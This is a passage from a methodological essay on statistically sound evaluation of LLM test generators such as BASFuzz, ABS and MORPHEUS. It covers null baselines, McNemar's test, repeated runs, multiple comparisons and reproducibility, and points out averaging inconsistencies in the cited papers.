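Seeds also need repeated checks. A model that is right about a seed only 60% of the time may happen to be right when the experimenters check its eligibility, and almost any search will then find a "failure" on that seed. Sending each seed to the model five times and keeping only those it gets right every time removes most such cases, since a seed with 60% accuracy has an 8% chance of passing.

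A null generator measures how many chance failures remain. Like the repetition baseline in the jailbreaking experiments, it resends the unchanged seed until a failure occurs or the budget runs out. One run with the largest budget in the comparison also gives the results for every smaller budget.

Suppose the null generator succeeds on 12% of texts and a real generator on 75%. If changed texts fail by accident as often as unchanged ones, the real generator's changes account for successes on at least 63% of the texts. The true share may be higher, because the generator might have succeeded anyway on some of the texts where an accident came first. A comparison should include reruns as well as the null generator, because reruns can detect accidents that happen only close to a label boundary. The null generator misses these because it never changes the seed text.

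### How far the sample can move a rate

Even if every success is real, the rates depend on which texts the experimenters drew. For two generators with success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ on separate random samples of $N$ texts each, the approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$p_A - p_B \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{N}}$$

With 1,000 texts and success rates near 75%, the margin of error for the difference between two generators is 3.8 percentage points. On Czech texts with Yi-1.5-34B, BASFuzz succeeded on 75.432% and MORPHEUS on 73.857%, a lead of 1.6 points. If these rates came from a single run on separate samples, the interval for the difference would be −2.2 to 5.4 points, so MORPHEUS could well be the better generator for Czech texts in general.

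The margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Halving it to 1.9 points takes 4,000 texts per generator. Using the same texts for both generators usually reduces the margin with much less work.

### Compare the generators text by text

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses an exam to illustrate the benefit of pairing. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both take the same exam, a difference in exam difficulty can't explain the 10-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence that the second model is better.

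For test generators, pairing means looking at the texts on which only one of the two succeeds. Texts that both break, or that neither breaks, say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If $b$ is the number of texts on which only generator A succeeds and $c$ the number on which only B does, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the generators are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here are two hypothetical comparisons on 1,000 texts, with success rates close to those of BASFuzz and MORPHEUS in the Czech example:

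| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 700 | 735 |
| Only A succeeds | 54 | 19 |
| Only B succeeds | 39 | 4 |
| Neither succeeds | 207 | 242 |
| Success rates of A and B | 75.4% and 73.9% | 75.4% and 73.9% |
| McNemar's statistic | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| p-value | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 95% interval for A's lead | −0.4 to 3.4 points | 0.6 to 2.4 points |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the generators are equally good. Luck could easily explain A's lead in the left column but hardly in the right one, even though the success rates are identical. Readers can't distinguish the two cases by success rates alone, so experimenters should publish the result for every text. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer. The exact probability for the right column is 0.003.

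The intervals come from the paired formula

$$\frac{b-c}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Wang found that, across many benchmarks and pairs of LLMs, the variance of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. If this also holds for test generators, the margin of error for 1,000 shared texts and rates near 75% is about 2.7 points instead of 3.8, which is still too large to confirm a lead of 1.6 points.

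### What six repetitions cover

Xiao and colleagues applied the Mann–Whitney U-test to the six runs of each experiment, at a significance level of 0.05. The test compares every run of one generator with every run of the other, which makes 36 comparisons when each has six runs. One generator has to do better in at least 31 of them for the difference to be significant.

The value of the repetitions depends on whether all six runs used the same texts, which the BASFuzz paper leaves unclear. Wang separates the variance of a result into two parts:

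$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big[\text{E}[A(x)]\big]}_{\text{between texts}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_x\big[\text{Var}[A(x)]\big]}_{\text{between runs on one text}}$$

Here $A(x)$ is 1 if the generator succeeds on text $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Repeating the experiment on the same texts reduces only the variation between runs. The table shows standard errors, in percentage points for 1,000 texts, for two generators that both average 75%. The first always succeeds on half of the texts and has a 50% chance on each of the others. The second always succeeds on three quarters of the texts and never on the rest. Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error for a single success rate.

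| | Chance decides on half of the texts | Chance plays no part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error after one run | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| After six runs on the same texts | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| After 1,000 runs on the same texts | 0.8 | 1.4 |

In the right column, all six runs give the same result, but it is still as uncertain as after one run. Suppose two generators of this kind differ by a single text in 1,000. One then wins all 36 comparisons, and the Mann–Whitney test gives the smallest p-value possible with six runs each, about 0.002. This shows that the same generator would win again on these texts, but provides no evidence about other texts.

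If Xiao and colleagues drew new texts for each run, their evidence is stronger, because each generator was tested on about 6,000 texts. The margin for the Czech comparison would then be 1.6 points, almost exactly as large as BASFuzz's lead. But sampling alone would make each run's rate vary by about 1.4 points, and BASFuzz would on average win only 28 or 29 of the 36 comparisons. Since Xiao and colleagues mark this lead as significant, it seems more likely that the runs shared their texts.

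The number of texts is also uncertain. If each of the six rates were out of 1,000 texts, their average would be a multiple of one sixtieth of a percentage point. MORPHEUS's average of 73.857% falls between two adjacent multiples, 73.850% and 73.867%. Xiao and colleagues may have left out texts that failed before any change, which would make the denominators smaller than 1,000 and the margins somewhat wider.

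When texts are plentiful, new texts are a better use of queries than repeated runs. For the generator in the left column, 6,000 searches give a standard error of 0.9 points as six runs on 1,000 texts and 0.6 points as one run on 6,000 texts. A few repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much the generator depends on its random choices.

If the experimenters repeat runs on the same texts, they should average each generator's results on each text and then compare these averages text by text. Treating six runs on 1,000 texts as 6,000 separate texts would make the interval too narrow.

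### Conclusions that changed in ordinary fuzzing

Researchers who fuzz ordinary programs have faced the same problem for longer. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers published since 2012 and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen papers did not report how many times each experiment was run, which probably means once. Of the other 15, 12 did not report how much the results varied.

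Klees and colleagues then ran their own comparison of AFL, a popular fuzzer, with AFLFast, an improved version. They generally ran at least 30 trials of 24 hours for each configuration and used more than 50,000 hours of processor time in total. On nm, a program that lists the symbols in a compiled file, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast about 800. The medians over 30 runs point the other way. They also depend on the file from which the fuzzers start and on the running time:

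| Program, starting files and time | AFL (median crashes) | AFLFast (median crashes) | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| nm, empty file, 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 | AFLFast |
| nm, one valid file, 24 hours | 23 | 24 | neither |
| nm, three sampled files, 6 hours | 0 | 4 | AFLFast |
| nm, three sampled files, 24 hours | 14 | 8 | AFL |
| gif2png, empty file, 24 hours | 39 | 51 | neither |

Repeating the runs would have corrected only the misleading results from single runs. Someone who ran AFL and AFLFast a thousand times starting from an empty file would have become very sure of AFLFast's lead on nm, but would not have learned that the lead disappears when they start from a valid file.

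A large number of crashes is also not necessarily a large sample. On another program, a common method counted 57,142 crashing inputs as distinct, but they came from just nine bugs. AFLFast found far more of these inputs than AFL, but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run. For language software, a thousand mistranslations with the same cause would be similarly weak evidence.

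Practice has been slow to change. None of the fuzzing studies listed in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) had 30 trials per experiment, the number Klees and colleagues used.

### The size of a difference

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. Arcuri and Briand note that two different algorithms almost never perform identically, so with enough runs nearly every comparison becomes significant. They recommend at least 1,000 runs on each problem where possible, together with a measure of effect size. None of the 16 papers they reviewed, all from 2009, reported a standardized effect size.

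A recommended statistic for results such as running times is $\hat{A}_{12}$, the probability that a run of generator A gives a higher value than a run of generator B. It works badly for averages over many texts because it doesn't measure how large the difference is. If all six of BASFuzz's runs beat all six of MORPHEUS's, $\hat{A}_{12}$ is 1 whether the lead is 1.6 points or 16 points.

For outcomes that are either success or failure, Arcuri and Briand recommend the odds ratio. Rates of 75.4% and 73.9% correspond to odds of about 3.07 to 1 and 2.83 to 1, so the ratio is 1.08. The odds ratio is useful for combining results from several studies, but a developer will find "16 more failing texts per 1,000" easier to understand. The interval matters as much as the estimate, because a lead of −2 to 5 points has the same midpoint as a lead of 1 to 2 points, but only the second rules out that the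 other generator is better.

They also recommend Fisher's exact test for success-or-failure outcomes. The test suits their setting, in which two algorithms each run many times on one problem. But it ignores pairing, so McNemar's test is better when two generators each run once on the same 1,000 texts.

Someone who has to choose a generator today can't wait for a statistically significant result. If two generators cost the same, it makes sense to take the one with the better result, even if the p-value for the difference is 0.3, as long as nobody presents the choice as proof that the chosen generator is better.

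### Many tests at once

The two main results tables in the BASFuzz paper list BASFuzz's success rate, change rate and perplexity in each of 30 settings. Xiao and colleagues mark 82 of these 90 values with an asterisk for significance, but give no p-values or measures of spread and don't say which competitor they tested against. It was probably the best one in each setting, because the only success rate without an asterisk is the one where BASFuzz leads MORPHEUS by 0.012 points. One asterisk doesn't fit that explanation, because it marks BASFuzz's perplexity of 61.4 on film reviews with InternLM2.5-20B, where ABFS has a better value of 58.1.

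If there were no real differences at all, about 5% of the tests, or four or five of the 90, would still come out significant. Chance therefore can't explain 82 asterisks, but it could explain a few of them, and nobody can tell which. With 15 independent tests and no real differences, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$$

The Bonferroni adjustment guards against this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For the 30 success rates, the level would fall from 0.05 to 0.0017. A Mann–Whitney test with six runs per generator can't produce a p-value below 0.0022, so none of BASFuzz's leads could be statistically significant, however large.

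Arcuri and Briand advise against the Bonferroni adjustment, partly because it tempts researchers to leave out comparisons so that the remaining ones become significant. They prefer reporting every p-value so that readers can adjust them if they wish. That works if the experimenters also name one main comparison in advance, such as the average lead over MORPHEUS on translation. They can then treat the other results as tentative evidence of where the lead is larger or smaller.

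### Other languages and other models

BASFuzz came first in all 15 translation settings. If the settings were 15 independent coin tosses, such a result would have a probability of 1 in 32,768. But they combine just three languages with five models, so they are not independent. These are BASFuzz's leads over MORPHEUS in percentage points:

| | Czech | German | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
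| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Phi-4 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.5 | 17.1 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Average | 3.7 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

Generalizing to other models means treating these five as a sample, so the sample size is five, however many texts each model translated. Using the averages in the last column, the 95% t-interval for BASFuzz's lead, which allows for the small sample, is 1.8 to 8.8 points. Generalizing to other languages relies on the three averages in the bottom row, which give an interval of −1.4 to 12.0 points. BASFuzz's lead would therefore probably hold for similar models on these three languages, but three languages are too few to predict whether it would hold for a fourth.

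Both intervals are optimistic because they are calculated as if Xiao and colleagues had drawn the models and languages at random from the ones a reader cares about. The researchers actually chose popular open models from 2024 and three Indo-European languages. Such choices can affect the result. Klees and colleagues found that AFLFast was generally better than AFL on three programs from one software collection, including nm. This agreed with AFLFast's published results. However, AFLFast had no significant advantage on two image and video programs.

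A developer who only translates German with Llama-3-70B can ignore the other 14 settings, but needs more German texts to get a precise result for that one. Someone who wants to claim that BASFuzz is better in general would learn more from testing 100 texts in each of 30 languages than 1,000 in each of three.

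## Compare results across papers and make reruns possible

Two papers by Xiao and colleagues give different success rates for ABS. The abstract of the ABS paper reports an average of 86.138%, while the 15 classification results for ABS in the BASFuzz paper average 73.3%. Both papers use Financial Phrasebank, AG's News and MR, and each tests five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They share four authors.

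### Recalculate the average first

Part of the gap apparently comes from an averaging error in the ABS paper. The paper reports an average success rate of 86.138% for ABS, but the 15 rates it lists average 81.452%. Using the lower figure narrows the 12.8-point gap by 4.7 points. The paper's 68.177% for PWWS is a plain average, so the authors apparently meant to report one for ABS too.

Other numbers in the text also differ from the results. Xiao and colleagues write that StressTest succeeded on 70.875% of texts from Financial Phrasebank, but the five rates in their table average 42.5%. In the abstract, they give 218.762 as the average number of queries that ABS saves compared with PWWS, but in the results section that number is the largest saving, and the smallest is 3.608.

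In the ABFS paper, Xiao and colleagues give ABFS an average of 64.330% on AG's News and a lead of 6.248 points over PWWS, but their table gives 63.484% and 5.966 points. They may have updated a number in one place and not the other, since a single AG's News result about 4.2 points higher would explain both mismatches. Anyone citing an average should recalculate it from the table.

### What could explain the remaining gap

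After the recalculation, ABS's average is still 8.1 points lower in the BASFuzz paper. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | ABS paper | BASFuzz paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral-7B v0.2, Llama-2-13B, InternLM2-20B, Yi-34B, Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B v0.3, Phi-4, InternLM2.5-20B, Yi-1.5-34B, Llama-3-70B |
| Texts | 1,000 random texts per experiment | 1,000 random texts per experiment |
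| Texts misclassified before any change | skipped | no stated rule |
| Classification prompt | printed for MR | not printed |
| Success | any wrong label | a flipped label |
| ABS's maximum beam width | adjusted to model and dataset | published settings |
| Runs | three | six |

The number of runs affects the precision of the average but shouldn't lower it. Different random texts could move the average by about two points at most, even if all five models shared the same texts. The success rules are practically the same.

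The rule for misclassified texts could explain the whole gap on its own. If the models mislabelled 10% of the unchanged texts and the BASFuzz experiments kept those texts in the denominator, 81.5% would become 73.3%. But the same rule would also lower the other generators' rates by a tenth, and that didn't happen:

| Generator | Average in the earlier papers | Average in the BASFuzz paper | Change in points |
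|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 81.5% | 73.3% | −8.1 |
| ABFS | 74.1% | 71.2% | −2.9 |
| PWWS | 68.2% | 66.3% | −1.9 |
| TextFooler | 65.5% | 67.9% | +2.4 |

A different counting rule could still have contributed if the newer models were easier to break, because the two effects would partly cancel. But that rule can't easily explain why ABS lost so much more than the others.

Most of ABS's loss comes from Mistral-7B. Its average on that model fell by 27.7 points, compared with 3.2 points on the other four models and their replacements. These are the success rates on Mistral-7B in the earlier papers and in the BASFuzz paper:

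| Dataset | ABS | ABFS | PWWS | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrasebank | 99% → 66% | 99% → 65% | 97% → 62% | 97% → 63% |
| AG's News | 98% → 67% | 43% → 68% | 44% → 68% | 40% → 66% |
| MR | 68% → 49% | 52% → 47% | 50% → 48% | 49% → 58% |

On Financial Phrasebank, all four generators lost between 33 and 35 points, so the cause is probably something they share, such as the model version, the prompt or the sample. On AG's News, ABS lost 31 points while the other three gained between 24 and 27, which suggests a difference in how ABS ran or an error in one of the results.

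In its own paper, ABS changed 9.1% of the words on AG's News with Mistral-7B and 11.0% on MR, but in the BASFuzz paper it changed only 1.2% and 2.8%. ABS may have searched much longer in the first experiment and succeeded on texts that needed many changes. If the second experiment allowed fewer rounds, that would explain both its lower success rates and its lower change rates. Unstable confidence scores, which Xiao and colleagues noticed with the older Mistral model, may also have contributed to the differences.

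The 98% is also worth checking because its exact value, 98.064%, is the same figure Xiao and colleagues report for ABFS on MR with Llama-2-13B. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, and the raw results would show which. This one entry strongly affects a comparison between the ABS and ABFS papers. ABS leads ABFS by 7.3 points across the two papers, but by only 3.9 when AG's News on Mistral-7B is excluded. In the BASFuzz experiments, where both generators were run side by side, ABS led by 2.1 points.

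The "published settings" don't fully specify ABS either. Its beam width was adjusted for each model and dataset, so there was no published value for Phi-4 or Llama-3-70B.

### Which findings carry over

Rankings seem to carry over from one paper to another better than rates do. ABS beat PWWS in all 15 settings in the ABS paper and in 14 of 15 in the BASFuzz paper. Rankings are less stable when two methods have similar results. PWWS led TextFooler by 2.6 points in the earlier results and trailed it by 1.6 in the later ones.

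Agreement between papers is weak evidence if they share results. The ABFS paper lists the same 75 baseline success rates as the ABS paper, to three decimal places. Fresh runs on random texts would almost certainly have produced slightly different values, so the later paper evidently reuses the earlier measurements. The 68.177% that both papers report for PWWS therefore counts as one measurement. Reusing results saves a lot of computing time and can be fair if ABFS ran under the same conditions.

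The BASFuzz experiments tested ABS again, but the two papers share authors, so this is not an independent rerun. The same mistake in the code could recur in every paper from the group. Another team that rebuilt ABS from its description would be more likely to notice such a mistake, and any step the description leaves out.

An explanation from one paper also may not hold in another. In the ABS paper, test cases generally transferred better from Llama-2-70B to Llama-2-13B than in the other direction. Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger models of the same design may be more robust. Judging by model size alone would give the wrong order for the BASFuzz paper, where test cases for the smaller Phi-4 worked on Llama-3-70B 84% to 90% of the time, but those for Llama-3-70B worked on Phi-4 only 49% to 66% of the time.

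### Repeat one old setting

The models, the prompt and ABS's settings changed together, so nobody can separate their effects using the published averages. A new paper can avoid this problem by repeating one setting from the old paper.

For example, ABS succeeded on 96.4% of texts from Financial Phrasebank with Llama-2-13B. If the new set-up gives about 96% on the same model, the set-up is unlikely to explain a large drop on a newer model. If it gives 80%, something other than the model has changed. A rerun on 300 texts would have a margin of error of about two points around 96%. Xiao and colleagues report 626 seconds per success in this setting, so the rerun would take about 50 hours, plus any time spent on failed searches that their average excludes.

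Reruns are best done on the same texts as the original experiment. If the new result differs, the next step is to restore the old prompt, then the old beam width, to see which one brings back the old rate.

### Open weights and hosted models

This kind of check requires the old model. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weight model can run it, but the provider of a hosted model decides how long it stays available and may change it without changing its name.

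The opening examples in two of the papers show why reruns are difficult. In one, Xiao and colleagues show a misclassification by "ChatGPT", a product that has used many models. In the other, they name ChatGPT o1-preview, which is more specific, but a reader can repeat the test only while OpenAI offers that model. A saved screenshot shows only that the error happened once, not how often it would happen again.

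Open weights don't guarantee the same output. "Mistral-7B" can mean v0.2 or v0.3, and the results above differ widely between them, although the version may not be the only cause. The software that runs the model can also change the output. One release of a library may use the temperature recommended by the model's publisher, while another uses its own default. Libraries can also format the prompt differently or store the weights with less precision to save memory. An experimenter can automatically record the model version and all these settings at the start of each run.

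Open models are better for testing whether one search method beats another, because other researchers can repeat the test years later. To support a claim about a product that uses a hosted model, the experimenter has to test that model, even if nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. A good compromise is to run the full comparison on open models and a smaller one on the hosted model, saving every reply.

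Experimenters can also check whether a hosted model changes during the test. They can send it the same 100 unchanged texts several times on the first day to see how much its labels normally vary, and then once a day after that. If two labels normally differ and 15 differ one day, the provider has probably changed something. Running every generator on one text before moving to the next, as in the earlier example, keeps such a change from affecting only the generators that run last.

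Replaying old test cases on a new model takes less compute than running a new search, but it makes the new model look more robust than it is, because a direct search usually succeeds on more texts. The corrected transfer rates for BASFuzz and its competitors suggest this.

### What to publish

The ABS, ABFS and BASFuzz papers all state that their code and data are public. Readers can see from the code what a generator can do, but they also need to know what happened in the reported runs.

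| What to publish | Question it lets a reader answer |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, library versions and decoding settings | Could a different result come from the model or the software that runs it? |
| Full prompts | Which instructions did the model receive, and which of their words could change? |
| All sampled seed inputs, including skipped ones | Did two papers use the same texts, and how many failed before any change? |
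| Every query and raw output | What would the result be with a smaller budget or another judge? |
| Judge version and settings | Would the same output get the same verdict today? |
| Result for every seed, including failures | On which texts do the generators differ, and could chance explain it? |
| Tuning trials for each generator | Did the winner get more attention than the others? |
| Excluded baselines, with reasons and pilot results | Might a missing generator have won? |

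The example prompt in Xiao and colleagues' ABFS paper has only 20 words, too few to explain average change rates as low as 0.9% on MR. The real prompt was probably much longer, and publishing it in full would have prevented the confusion.

Published inputs also let readers check whether a test is valid, which they can't do from a success rate alone. In the ABFS paper's opening example, one of the changes turns "boosting" investor optimism into "dampening" it. Xiao and colleagues count "negative" as a wrong answer because the original text was positive. But the change reverses the meaning of that part of the text, so "negative" is at least defensible.

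Saving everything takes little space. The record for each query should include the seed, the generator, the run, the changed input, the raw reply and the time. At two kilobytes per query, the 360,000 queries in the earlier German comparison would take 720 megabytes. Failed searches are just as easy to save, because ABS, ABFS and BASFuzz all return their best candidate even when none succeeds.

These records also help when the original judge was a hosted model that is no longer available or a grammar checker whose rules have changed. The researcher should then rescore the old and new outputs with the same current judge instead of comparing old scores with new ones. Rescoring requires no new queries to the model under test.

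Readers can rescore a recorded search more reliably with a looser success threshold than with a stricter one. Suppose a search for mistranslations stopped at a BLEU score of 0.18 because the threshold was 0.2. If a reader prefers 0.3, the record shows which query first produced a score below it, so the reader can calculate the new success rate and query count exactly, provided the threshold only decides when the search stops. If the reader prefers 0.1, the record shows no success, but the search might have found one if it had continued. Experimenters who expect disagreement about the threshold should therefore search with the strictest plausible one.

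Developers may train later models on published test cases, deliberately or by accident. A later model may then pass those cases and still fail on similar new ones. Publishing the generator too helps, because others can then run it on texts written after the model was trained.
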